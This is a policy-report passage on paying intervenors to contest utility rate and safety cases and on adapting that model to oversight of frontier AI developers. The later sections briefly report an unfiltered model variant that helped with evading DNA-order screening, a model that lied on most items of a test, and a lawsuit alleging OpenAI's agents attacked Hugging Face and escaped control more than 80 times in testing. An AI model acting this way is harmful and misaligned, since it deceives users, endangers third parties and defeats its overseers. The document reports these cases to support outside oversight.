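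Much therefore depends on the supervisor, which would have to recognise a weak rule before replacing it. To do that, it would need people who understand frontier models. A private body could reduce the number of experts the government needs, but the government would still have to find and pay some.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Agreements would tie each developer's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

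This plan does more than Thomas's to protect standard-setting, where developers are most likely to share an interest in leniency. But it needs steady public or charitable funding and involves several organisations in each decision. It also does not specify who could stop a developer that failed an evaluation, whereas Thomas's supervisor could suspend a model or impose a large fine.

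## Paying outsiders to contest a company's case

An intervenor can choose which questions to raise, use discovery to get the company's documents, and argue for a different decision, whereas an auditor or monitor mostly answers questions that someone else has chosen. Intervening takes lawyers and experts, whom few customer groups can afford. Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026) count thirteen American states that now have schemes to pay some of these groups' costs. They wrote their paper, *Powering Participation*, for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and Gridworks, two non-profits that favour such schemes.

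### Four kinds of critic

Suppose a utility asks to charge customers $15 million a year for trimming trees near its power lines. Four kinds of people might question the request.

The commission's staff check whether the crews did the work and whether the price was reasonable. They also have to consider the company's finances, whereas the consumer advocate can simply argue that $15 million is too much. A funded intervenor usually speaks for a narrower group, such as people who rely on powered medical equipment at home. It might accept the $15 million and argue that crews should start with the lines serving those people. A resident might write that the power on one street has failed six times since January.

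The resident's letter goes into the file, but it usually carries less weight than testimony, because the resident hasn't sworn to it and the company can't cross-examine the resident about it. The letter is mainly useful as a lead, because staff or an intervenor can then ask the company for that street's outage records, which do count as evidence.

California has a large consumer advocate as well as funded intervenors. The Public Advocates Office has a team of analysts, engineers, lawyers and policy experts, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The office is part of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), but the governor appoints and can remove its director. In 2012, under an earlier name, it had 137 authorised positions and took part in 176 proceedings, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013). Its acting director told the auditors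 that intervenors added expertise and sometimes took up issues the office had not pursued.

An office that represents all customers also has trouble taking sides between them. If the commission lowers prices for disabled customers, other customers pay slightly more, and the office represents both. A group that speaks only for disabled customers can argue for the lower prices without that conflict.

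### Why customers don't pay for it themselves

In the earlier example of a company with a million household customers, each percentage point of allowed return was worth $20 million a year. Suppose that a lawyer and a finance expert would cost $500,000 to challenge it. Customers as a whole would come out ahead if the challenge lowered the return by just 0.025 percentage points for one year, since

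0.025 × $20 million = $500,000.

Each household's share of the cost would be 50 cents. But households that didn't pay would get the same lower price as those that did, so a group relying on donations would probably raise far less than $500,000.

Commissions generally let a utility recover the reasonable cost of its own lawyers and experts through its prices, so it doesn't have to ask for donations. If the company spends $3 million arguing for higher prices and a million households bear the full cost equally, each pays $3.

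In the 1980s California tried funding outsiders through both donations and direct payment. A federal law of 1978 had encouraged commissions to pay intervenors in certain cases, and in 1981 California's commission set up a broader scheme of its own. It also ordered Pacific Gas and Electric to let a consumer group, The Utility Reform Network (TURN), put appeals for money in the company's billing envelopes. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that this order violated the company's freedom of speech. A state law has governed the payment scheme since 1985.

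### How California pays

A group that wants payment must file a notice of intent within 30 days of the prehearing conference, according to the CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program*. The conference is the first meeting at which the judge and the parties plan the case. The notice describes what the group plans to do and what it expects to spend. Filing it doesn't guarantee payment, but it lets the judge warn a group that isn't eligible. In one case the auditors examined, the judge didn't warn the group, which took part in the whole case and claimed more than $45,000 before learning that it didn't qualify as a representative of customers.

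The group must also show significant financial hardship. An individual has to disclose their finances to the commission. An organisation only has to show that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part, which is the 50-cent problem described above, so even a well-funded organisation can pass. In 2010 the commission accepted one group's argument that an average household's utility bill was far smaller than the $150,000 the group expected to spend. A former coordinator of the scheme told the auditors that the commission had deliberately made the test easy to pass.

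The group then takes part in the case at its own expense, recording who worked on which issue and for how long. It has 60 days after the commission's final decision to file a claim. The group must show that it made a "substantial contribution" by matching passages in its own filings to passages in the decision. The clearest proof is that the commission adopted its argument or recommendation, but the commission has also paid for arguments it rejected when it found that they had improved its deliberations.

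Courts have limited these payments. In 2011 AT&T asked for approval to buy T-Mobile, then withdrew before the commission ruled. The commission paid TURN and another group for nearly all their work anyway. AT&T sued, and in *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2016) a state appeals court held that groups can be eligible for payment even when a case ends early, but only for contributions to orders or rulings the commission made. The commission then awarded roughly the same sums again, and in 2018 the court again told it to tie the money to specific successes.

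The judge and the commission's analysts then decide what the work was worth. They compare hourly rates with market rates for people of similar training and experience, using a study that the commission adopted after the auditors criticised its earlier one. They also cut hours that seem excessive or duplicate another party's work. The former coordinator said that if a five-page filing contains one page of real analysis, the commission pays for one page. In a sample of 20 decisions, the auditors found that the commission had cut $788,000, or 13 percent, from claims totalling $6.1 million. High hourly rates and excessive hours accounted for about 60 percent of the cuts.

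The utility in the case usually pays the award and adds the cost to its prices. When a case concerns a whole industry, the commission pays from fees that the utilities collect from customers across the state.

### Waiting for the money

California law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim, but the commission faces little consequence for missing the deadline. Between 2008 and 2012 it met the deadline for 6 percent of claims, and it decided 30 percent of them more than six months late. A former coordinator told the auditors that judges often handled 12 to 14 proceedings at once and had several other legal deadlines to meet.

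Claims still face long delays. The CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists 136 claims pending on 3 August 2026, for a total of nearly $20 million. Of these, 114 had passed the 75-day limit and 34 were more than a year old. The oldest dated from January 2023. The Green Power Institute claimed $16,525 in November 2024, and its claim reached the commission's agenda in September 2026. The CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute* sets the award at $5,573.70, about a third of the amount claimed.

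A group's wait for payment begins long before it files its claim. One organisation told Westbrook and colleagues that it takes about 30 months, on average, from the opening of a case to payment. Some groups borrow at 9 or 10 percent in the meantime. A group that borrowed $200,000 for two years at 10 percent simple interest would owe $40,000 in interest. The commission pays interest on overdue awards, but at a much lower rate, so a group can win its whole claim and still lose money. One intervenor brought its banker to a meeting with the regulators to show that the payments were real and what the delays were costing.

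### Grants, caps and stricter tests

Michigan decides which groups to fund before they do the work. Its five-member Utility Consumer Participation Board gives grants to groups representing residential customers. The governor appoints the members, who can't have recent financial ties to a utility or belong to an organisation that is seeking money. A group can collect up to 85 percent of its grant as it incurs expenses, and the rest once the board has approved its final report. In 2024 the board awarded $2.14 million to five groups, which took part in 15 cases. The fund that pays for these grants also gives the state's attorney general about $1.9 million a year to act as consumer advocate.

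Grants let a small group avoid most of the borrowing it would otherwise need. But the board has to judge a plan instead of finished work, and most of the money is gone by the time the board can see whether the plan succeeded.

Minnesota pays afterwards, like California, but its test is stricter. A group must have "materially assisted" the commission, and under a 2023 law this means satisfying six conditions. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) lists them:

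1. the group made a unique contribution and represented an interest that would otherwise have gone without adequate representation;
2. its evidence or arguments were an important factor in reaching a fair decision;
3. its position served a public purpose;
4. its evidence or arguments would not otherwise have been in the record;
5. it was active in any stakeholder process that formed part of the case;
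6. the commission adopted at least part of its position.

The law is more generous in other ways, covering groups that file comments without becoming formal parties and many kinds of case besides requests for higher prices. Even so, few groups have used it. The commission awarded $124,318 in 2024, $20,207 in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. The commission suggests that the fall may be partly because it decided no rate cases for large utilities in that time, as those cases cost groups the most. When an award covers an issue common to several companies, the commission divides the bill among them by revenue. One small utility's share was $4.23.

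Idaho caps intervenor funding at $40,000 per case, regardless of the case's size, and all the intervenors must share it. At $300 an hour, that pays for about 133 hours of work. If four groups split it equally, each gets about 33 hours, which is hardly enough for an expert to read a large filing, let alone rebuild the company's calculations.

Illinois tried the strictest rule, a 2021 law under which the state paid a group only if the commission adopted one of its recommendations on a significant issue. In 2025 the state made seven awards totaling $468,730, while more than $6 million in the fund remained unspent. Since June 2026, a group has qualified for payment unless the commission finds its participation immaterial.

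| State | When the group is paid | What it must show | Limit | Recent sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | After the final decision | Financial hardship and a substantial contribution | None | Nearly $20 million in claims pending in August 2026 |
| Michigan | Mostly during the case, from a grant | A plan to represent residential customers, then a final report | About $2.1 million a year in all | $2.14 million in 2024 |
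| Minnesota | After the final order | Six conditions, including that the commission adopted part of its position | $75,000 for a contested case, or $50,000 a year if it lasts over a year | $124,318 in 2024, $20,207 in 2025 |
| Idaho | After the final order | A substantial contribution | $40,000 a case, shared by all | At most $40,000 a case |
| Illinois | Mostly after the case | That its participation was not immaterial (since June 2026) | Money in the fund, which receives about $1.5 million a year | $468,730 in 2025 |

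Colorado has had a funding law since 1996 but has never paid anyone under it. The law requires a group to offer a perspective different from the state consumer advocate's, and it doesn't say where the money should come from.

### Claimed savings

Supporters of intervenor funding often cite savings far larger than the payments. In one California case, the commission estimated that an intervenor's work had saved customers $354 million, and paid the intervenor $784,000. In another, it estimated savings of about $130 million and paid $586,000. TURN received $24.8 million from 2020 to early 2024 and, by its own accounting, saved Californians hundreds of millions of dollars in that period (Sforza, in the Orange County Register).

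Michigan's board publishes an estimate of how much each grant saved customers. The grants it closed in 2024 came to about $821,000, and their estimated savings add up to $598 million. But that total counts some savings twice. For example, two groups opposed an electricity price increase by Consumers Energy, and the board lists the same $124 million for each. Without such repeats, the total is about $454 million, which would still mean that each dollar of grant money saved customers more than $550.

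These figures mostly show how much less the company got than it asked for, and the intervenor's objections are only one of several possible reasons for the difference. In the earlier example, a company wanted to collect $560 million a year. If an intervenor objects and the commission allows $540 million, the claimed saving is $20 million. But the commission's staff and the consumer advocate objected too, and without the intervenor the commission might have allowed $543 million. In that case, the intervenor saved customers $3 million. The company may also have asked for more than it expected to get, which makes everyone's savings look larger.

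In one Michigan case, DTE Electric asked to raise household rates by 13.9 percent and was allowed 6.38 percent. Westbrook and colleagues credit the reduction to two groups paid by the state's Utility Consumer Representation Fund. But the fund also pays the attorney general to contest such cases, and commission staff examine them too, so the two groups may not deserve all the credit. By contrast, an older report by the Utility Consumer Participation Board, the *Utility Consumer Representation Fund Annual Report 2013*, credits grantees with some savings only "in conjunction with other parties".

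Findings that a group contributed something new have a different weakness. In every award order, the Minnesota commission concludes that the group's evidence or arguments would not otherwise have been in the record, but it can't pay a group without reaching that conclusion. The details in the orders are more convincing. When the commission was deciding how gas companies should plan their future supplies, the Citizens Utility Board of Minnesota drafted the framework that the other parties started from, and it brought in evidence of what other states do.

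### Evidence from surveys, audits and comparisons

Westbrook and colleagues surveyed or interviewed more than 64 regulators and advocates, and wrote six case studies of state schemes. They report near-universal support for the schemes, but most of the people they spoke to run them or get money from them, and they don't list utilities among the kinds of people interviewed. EDF itself had nine claims pending in California in August 2026, for about $538,000. The criticisms are stronger evidence than the praise because they come from people who want the schemes to succeed. Some interviewees said intervenors repeat one another, and a few join a case only for the money.

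The California State Auditor had no such stake, and concluded that the scheme was meeting one of its basic aims. The auditors reviewed a sample of 20 decisions, which they chose by judgement instead of at random. The decisions covered 15 proceedings, in which groups had represented low-income customers, minorities, particular regions and the environment. The auditors checked whether the commission had followed the law and whether a variety of groups had taken part, but they didn't try to measure whether prices would have been higher without those groups.

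To measure that, a researcher has to compare cases that had an organised opponent with similar cases that didn't. The best such work is on consumer advocates, which many states created in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), the economists Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared electricity rate cases in states with and without an advocate, and found that commissions allowed utilities lower returns in states that had one.

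This is better evidence than a list of savings, because the comparison takes some account of what commissions do anyway. But states didn't adopt advocates at random. Holburn and Richard Vanden Bergh had earlier linked the creation of advocates to competition in state elections. A state where voters are angry about electricity prices may get an advocate and tougher commissioners at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects completely.

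An advocate can also change a result by settling with the company rather than winning before the commission. Stephen Littlechild, a former head of Britain's electricity regulator, studied settlements between utilities and Florida's consumer advocate, the Office of Public Counsel. In papers published in 2009, he described large price cuts and agreements that fixed prices for several years and shared revenue above a set level with customers. In return, the companies got more freedom in their accounting and fewer reviews of their profits. Littlechild argued that customers did better than they would have if the commission had decided the cases. That is plausible, since the advocate could offer the companies things they wanted. But the evidence comes from one state with an unusually active advocate, and nobody knows what the commission would have ordered.

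Like black-box settlements, such agreements can also lower prices without doing much to close the expertise gap.

Neither study covers funded private groups. A consumer advocate has a permanent staff and a legal right to appear, while a private group may have two lawyers and a grant for one case, so the results for advocates may not apply to private groups. Better evidence may soon come from Connecticut, which started a scheme in 2024. It must have an outside evaluator assess the scheme's effects, and expected to publish the results by the end of 2026. However, the first round had only five applicants, which is very few for measuring effects. Illinois may eventually be more informative because it loosened its rules on a known date, so researchers could compare its cases before and after the change with those of a neighbouring state whose rules stayed the same.

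There is fairly good evidence so far that consumer advocates lower prices. There is also good evidence that funded intervenors provide analysis the commission would otherwise lack, but only weak evidence of how much this changes its decisions.

### Customers pay for both sides

The most common complaint is that customers pay both for the utility's lawyers to argue for higher prices and for someone else's lawyers to argue for lower ones. Customers do pay for both nearly everywhere. Indiana is an exception because its scheme is funded by investment income from a trust that began with $3 million from a settlement over an abandoned nuclear plant.

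The reply is that customers already pay for the company's side of the case, and paying for the other side is cheap compared with what is at stake. California's awards averaged about $5 million a year from 2008 to 2012. In the example above, a $500,000 intervention paid for itself by lowering the return by 0.025 percentage points. That doesn't prove that any particular intervention is worth the money, and a group that repeats the consumer advocate's testimony wastes whatever it is paid. But the scheme as a whole would lose customers money only if the interventions achieved very little.

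### A few groups collect most of the money

Ten groups received 84 percent of California's awards between 2008 and 2012, and TURN alone received half. TURN's claims make up about two-fifths of the money pending in August 2026. Awards are even more concentrated in a separate California scheme for hearings on insurance prices. One group, Consumer Watchdog, collected $1.43 million in 2025, nearly all that the state's insurance department awarded that year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The insurance commissioner has proposed changes meant to spread the money among more groups.

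Part of the explanation is that experience helps in this work. TURN has 12 lawyers and five policy analysts, who work on about 100 proceedings in a typical year. They can remember what a company said in its last three rate cases, while a commission with high staff turnover may not. TURN may also benefit from knowing how to write a claim. It received 94 percent of what it asked for in the audited years, while groups outside the top ten received 67 percent. In March 2025, the commission paid one of its claims, for $182,766.25, in full (CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2025)). But regular participation isn't enough by itself. The Greenlining Institute, which had the fifth-largest total, received less than half of what it claimed.

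A few expert groups may be enough for a commission that wants good analysis, but not for one that wants to hear from everybody. Westbrook and colleagues heard that people close to having their power cut off often go unrepresented, even where there is funding. Paying in advance would help, because only an organisation with savings or credit can wait 30 months to be paid, but it may not be enough. Maine moved its funding to the start of the case in 2024 and put no cap on it, and by May 2026 only one group had applied.

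Some of the groups that the California auditors examined also depended on awards for 90 percent or more of their revenue. Such a group has a reason to join the cases that pay best, which may not be the ones that matter most to customers.

### Cases take longer

More parties mean more testimony to read and more witnesses to question. One interviewee who valued intervenors admitted that "it does slow everything down" when they don't know the process. In Colorado, some people were wary of attracting more parties because the commission was already short of staff. Extra parties, along with a staff shortage, may also have slowed New York's rate cases.

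Commissions can limit the burden of extra parties. Judges can ask groups with similar positions to share a witness or file jointly, and California reduces payments to groups that duplicate each other's work. Where the law sets a deadline for the whole case, extra parties have to compete for the available time. The deadline protects the company from delay, but it leaves the commission's staff with more to read in the same number of months. Funding intervenors therefore doesn't remove the need for staff, and may increase it.

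### Commissions judge the critics they fund

In most states, the people a group was trying to persuade, or their employees, decide whether it deserves payment. Interviewees in Wisconsin said that whether environmental groups counted as representing the public had depended on the commissioners' politics. In California, one group submitted the same hourly rate for the same outside lawyer in three cases, and three judges approved three different rates. Another kept careful records but still wasn't paid for some of the time it claimed, and said it felt tempted to inflate its hours next time.

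A group that expects to appear before the same commissioners for the next ten years might also be reluctant to criticize them. It could attack the company's forecast but hesitate to say that the commission should have caught the error last time. This reluctance would be very hard to detect, and none of the surveys or audits tested for it.

Some states have moved the decision away from the commission. Michigan has an independent board. In Illinois an outside administrator reviews each claim, and its recommendation takes effect automatically if the commission doesn't act in time, which also addresses delay. Indiana has moved the decision furthest, to a trust whose five committee members represent the organisations that signed the original settlement. Departing members or their organisations choose the replacements. Politicians can't easily interfere with the trust, but it publishes almost nothing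 about its awards, so groups don't know who else has received money, or how much. Independence protects critics from the commission, but it needs to come with published decisions and some way to replace the people who make them.

### Paying for agreement

A group that gets paid only when the commission adopts its position has a financial reason to say what the commission is already inclined to believe. Suppose a group can spend $100,000 on one of two arguments. The first has a 90 percent chance of success and would save customers $1 million. The second has a 30 percent chance and would save them $30 million.

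| Argument | Expected saving for customers | Expected payment to the group | Group's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $900,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Ambitious | $9 million | $30,000 | $70,000 |

The ambitious argument is worth ten times as much to customers on average, so they would want the group to make it, but the group can much better afford to make the safe one. People involved in the Illinois scheme described this effect under the 2021 rule, saying that groups were reluctant to raise new or uncertain points, especially small groups without a track record. The rule also worked badly when parties settled, because the commission then didn't adopt any one party's position.

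The Illinois rule, which pays outside groups only when the commission accepts their arguments, fails worst when the commission is wrong. South Carolina had no scheme for funding such groups when its commission approved another $831 million for the V.C. Summer reactors, which were later abandoned. Under the Illinois rule, a group that hired an engineer to argue against the spending would have received nothing, even though it was right.

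California's broader test deals with part of this, because the commission can pay for an argument that it rejects but finds useful. But the commission still has to recognise good criticism that it disagrees with, and the AT&T rulings have pushed it back towards rewarding success. Michigan's board avoids the difficulty by promising most of the money before anyone knows who will win. Some of its grants will therefore pay for weak arguments, but that is easier to tolerate when each grant is under $120,000 and the cases are worth tens of millions.

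## Public participation when the issue is safety

A group that helps to prevent an explosion has no visible result to point to, unlike one that helps to lower a price. Suppose an old gas pipeline has a 1 percent chance of exploding each year, and an outside engineer persuades the commission to order inspections that halve the risk. If an explosion would cost $1 billion, the inspections are worth $5 million a year. But the chance of ten years without an explosion is about 90 percent without the inspections and 95 percent with them, so ten such years would be almost no evidence that the engineer was right, just as an AI developer's years without a disaster are almost no evidence of its safety.

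A more practical question is whether outsiders found a specific fault, such as a missing record or a wrong assumption, that the regulator's staff had overlooked. A few nuclear, pipeline and wildfire cases help answer it.

### Why American nuclear regulators refused to pay

In November 1976 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided not to fund intervenors who couldn't afford to take part in its proceedings. The Comptroller General, who rules on how federal agencies may spend their money, had said in February that the NRC could pay an intervenor if it couldn't reach a decision without that intervenor's help. The same opinion gave a looser test, which allowed funding if an intervenor was needed to represent opposing views adequately. The NRC adopted the stricter test and said it couldn't imagine a case that would meet it, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund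 Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977).

The NRC also advised Congress against a general funding scheme. It argued that funded intervenors would add little, because reactor safety was already well understood and its expert staff examined applications diligently. It also argued that they would delay licences and that the scheme might cost several million dollars. The NRC thought the national environmental groups had money but preferred to spend it elsewhere.

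It made one exception, asking Congress for $200,000 to fund outsiders in a rulemaking on plutonium fuel because many of the issues were new and the decision would have far-reaching effects. Frontier AI fits that exception much better than it fits the general rule, since nobody can yet claim that the science of testing models is well advanced.

One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, dissented. He wrote that intervenors had pushed the NRC into necessary action and, by challenging its staff's public positions, had often raised points it would otherwise have missed. Recent history supported this. In 1972 the NRC's predecessor held hearings on whether emergency cooling would work if a reactor lost its water. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups cross-examined the agency's experts, and their main achievement was getting some of those experts to state serious doubts of their own on the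 record. The agency tightened its rules the next year.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the instruments misled its operators. Reactor safety was evidently less well understood than the NRC had thought. But funding intervenors might not have prevented the accident, because one of the main issues the reactor's opponents raised during licensing was whether it could survive the crash of a heavy aircraft.

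Later in 1976, in a decision about the Food and Drug Administration, the Comptroller General relaxed the stricter test. GAO's *Financial Assistance to Intervenors in Proceedings of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) confirmed that the relaxed test applied to the NRC. The NRC could pay a group that couldn't afford to take part, if the agency could reasonably expect the group to contribute substantially to a full and fair decision. A House committee had said in a report that the NRC's budget included no money for intervenors, but the report wasn't law. Congress soon banned the payments in the appropriation act itself, and in 1992 it extended the ban to future acts.

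### Canada's participant funding

Canada has paid for participation in nuclear cases since 2011. Under the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program*, a group applies for money for a particular case, signs an agreement, and gets its eligible expenses back after filing the required reports. The commission sets a maximum amount for each funding opportunity. The money is meant to bring in "value-added" information. An entry in the Canadian government's service inventory, also titled *Participant Funding Program*, defines this as information that is new, distinctive and relevant.

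The programme also pays outsiders to check the regulator's work. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists an agreement with the Nuclear Transparency Project, a non-profit, to review the commission staff's oversight reports for 2024 and take part in the meeting about them. An AI office with one virologist would benefit from a similar arrangement, because nobody else on its staff could tell if the virologist made a mistake.

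Outsiders found a gap in at least one Canadian assessment. At hearings in 2012 on refurbishing the Darlington nuclear station near Toronto, intervenors objected that the assessment had not covered an accident as severe as Fukushima the year before. The commission then had its staff study such an accident. It's hard to know whether funding made the difference, because well-established campaign groups would probably have raised the point anyway.

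The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program Evaluation Final Report* covers the three fiscal years to 2013–14 and uses interviews, surveys, comparisons with other programmes and data from seven hearings. These methods can show who took part and how useful people found the programme, but are poorly suited to showing whether any nuclear plant became safer. A later audit checked whether managers had followed the programme's rules.

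### California after San Bruno and the wildfires

On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Neither the utility commission's staff nor any intervenor had found the defective weld that caused the explosion. Federal investigators found it afterwards, along with company records that wrongly described the pipe as seamless.

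TURN, the consumer group that collects the most intervenor funding in California, then filed evidence on the company's plan to test and replace its pipes. The commission agreed that shareholders should pay to test some of the pipes with missing records. The decision saved customers money, but it mostly settled who would pay for the work rather than which pipes were dangerous.

The city of San Bruno sued to get the commission's emails, which revealed friendly private contacts between the company and senior officials. The company later disclosed that its executives had lobbied officials about which judge would hear one of its cases, and in 2018 it accepted a $97.5 million penalty over such contacts. The commission's staff were badly placed to expose misconduct by their own superiors. The city paid its own costs because California's scheme did not then pay local governments.

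Funded groups have had more influence on wildfire safety. In 2009 the commission rejected San Diego Gas & Electric's plan to cut off power in dangerous winds. Schools, water districts and disability groups had pointed out that a shut-off could stop medical equipment in people's homes and the pumps that supply water for firefighting. Companies now use shut-offs widely, but must warn customers and help those most at risk.

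The Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a residents' group in San Diego County, has received intervenor funding for physicist Joseph Mitchell's work on fires started by power lines. The group pressed the commission to make companies keep consistent records of these fires, and in 2014 the commission ordered the large electric companies to do so. Commission staff helped design the record-keeping system, so the group doesn't deserve all the credit.

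In these cases, outsiders mostly noticed dangers that an assessment had left out, asked for data that nobody was collecting, or exposed what insiders already knew. They rarely found hidden technical defects. Most of these contributions require access to documents and witnesses, but some don't require expertise as deep as the company's.

### Who already checks AI developers

Some outsiders test frontier models at the developer's invitation. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. An early variant of the model, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading this screening. SecureBio reported this, and within days OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request, according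 to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The flaw was in one layer of protection, since variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, but an outsider still found it before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names two other outside testers, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute.

Other groups work only from what developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks against a list of risk-management practices, and the median developer got 20 percent for governance and 17 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. It also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) tracks 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured.

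The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, checks whether developers keep their safety commitments. The table shows four of its complaints. The first three come from the group's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

| Developer | Commitment | Complaint | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | Not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a set test | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |
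| Google, February 2026 | To run new evaluations after a material improvement | Relied on an older model's evaluations for a much stronger update | The update ran on the older model, and extra tests showed it was safe |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Extra safeguards for models with "high" cyber ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without them | They apply only if the model can also work alone for long periods |
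| OpenAI, September 2026 | To give each new model a risk tier in four categories | Published no tiers for three releases | It is confident that it complies with the law |

An intervenor in a rate case can choose its own questions and make the utility answer them. A tester invited by an AI developer can examine the model, but depends on the developer for access and usually for the choice of what to test. A watchdog can ask whatever it likes but can't make anyone answer.

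### What happened to the complaints about OpenAI

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so both complaints about OpenAI alleged a breach of the law. The February complaint depended largely on the framework's wording, which OpenAI called "ambiguous". OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the long-range autonomy that would trigger the safeguards. It also said it had no definitive way to measure that autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

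A judge at a utility commission could have dealt with much of this dispute in a few weeks. Deciding what the safeguards clause meant requires careful reading but no AI expertise. Midas could then have asked for the substitute tests and questioned one of the experts who relied on them.

The September complaint was simpler. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company had published no tiers for any major model released since it adopted the framework in May. OpenAI had assessed its models under a different framework, but Midas said that framework didn't cover loss of control. An official would need no technical knowledge to check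 whether the tiers exist.

The attorney general did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 16 November. The first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The attack did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

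The suit alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to describe all the incidents. The office says its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, even a state with a large legal staff struggled to get answers. A lawsuit gives the state more power to compel answers, but Midas has no right to see the evidence or add its own questions.

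### What a funded challenger would need

SB 53 rests on an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as trusting developers to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. Like the New York and Illinois laws, SB 53 requires reports and sets penalties, but it has no procedure for a critic to file a complaint, get an answer from the developer and receive a ruling. To add one, a legislature would have to supply five things.

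The first is a docket, meaning a numbered case with a public file, a timetable and an official who must issue a decision. In a rate case, the company's request creates the docket, but American developers don't have to request anything. A state could instead open a yearly case on whether each large developer had followed its framework, and let outsiders file complaints in between. The developer might have 21 days to answer and the official 60 days to rule. This wouldn't delay any release, so the NRC's worry about slower licences wouldn't apply. But it also means a challenger could win only after the model was in use, unless the official could also order temporary limits.

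Second, the law must say who has standing, the right to bring a challenge. The NRC generally presumes that people living within 50 miles of a reactor have a stake in its licence. Distance can't settle who has a stake in an AI model, and a small office couldn't handle the challenges if everyone on the internet qualified. The NRC also requires opponents to state a specific objection and support it with facts or expert opinion before it grants a hearing. An AI office could do the same, but it should accept objections based on public documents, because challengers can't cite test results they haven't yet seen.

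Challengers would also need access to evidence. Vetted experts could read confidential documents under a protective order, as in a rate case, but some claims can be checked only by testing the model. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report. The law could guarantee a minimum testing period and bar developers from cutting off testers who report unfavourable results. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from legal action when they test in good faith.

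The test for a useful contribution needs the most care. Canada's standard of new, distinctive and relevant information is a reasonable start, because an official can apply it without knowing whether an accident would have happened. A challenger could meet it by finding a flaw that a second team can reproduce, a contradiction between two documents, or a danger missing from the developer's assessment.

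Suppose the office offers $200,000 to test one safety claim and pays most of it as the work proceeds. Paying only for bad news would give challengers a reason to exaggerate. But if the fee didn't depend on what they found, they might not try very hard, and a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. As a compromise, the office could pay the full fee for any properly documented test, plus a bonus of perhaps $50,000 if a second team reproduces a serious flaw. This wouldn't reward good criticism of a framework's logic, so the office would still have to use its judgement there.

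Finally, the challenges need funding. Ten a year at $200,000 each would cost $2 million, excluding bonuses and second teams. That is 0.002 percent of the combined revenue of the five developers in the earlier assessment example. The statute should explicitly authorize this use of the money. The NRC's power to fund intervenors was lawful but only implied, so the agency could easily decline to use it and Congress could easily take it away.

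Koivula and Tlaie have proposed something similar, but their pooled fund would choose assessors and pay them to evaluate models, whereas a funded challenger would decide for itself which claim looked weakest. Their plan would also give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference and penalize companies that retaliate. Challengers would need both protections at least as much, since they would be arguing openly against a company whose cooperation they might want for the next test.

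## Whether the utility experience carries over to frontier AI

A legislature could supply all five of these things and still be disappointed, because the tools it was borrowing grew up in an industry very unlike AI. The case for borrowing them rests on four premises:

1. The tools improved utility commissions' decisions.
2. They did so for reasons that also hold for AI.
3. The conditions they need exist in AI, or lawmakers could create them.
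4. A regulator that learns more will act on what it learns.

### Whether the tools improved decisions

In *What Can Regulators Regulate* (1962), Stigler and Friedland tested economists' long-held assumption that commissions kept electricity prices down. They compared prices across American states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states still had no commission, and allowed for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydroelectric power. Prices in the regulated states were less than 5 percent lower, and the difference was statistically weak.

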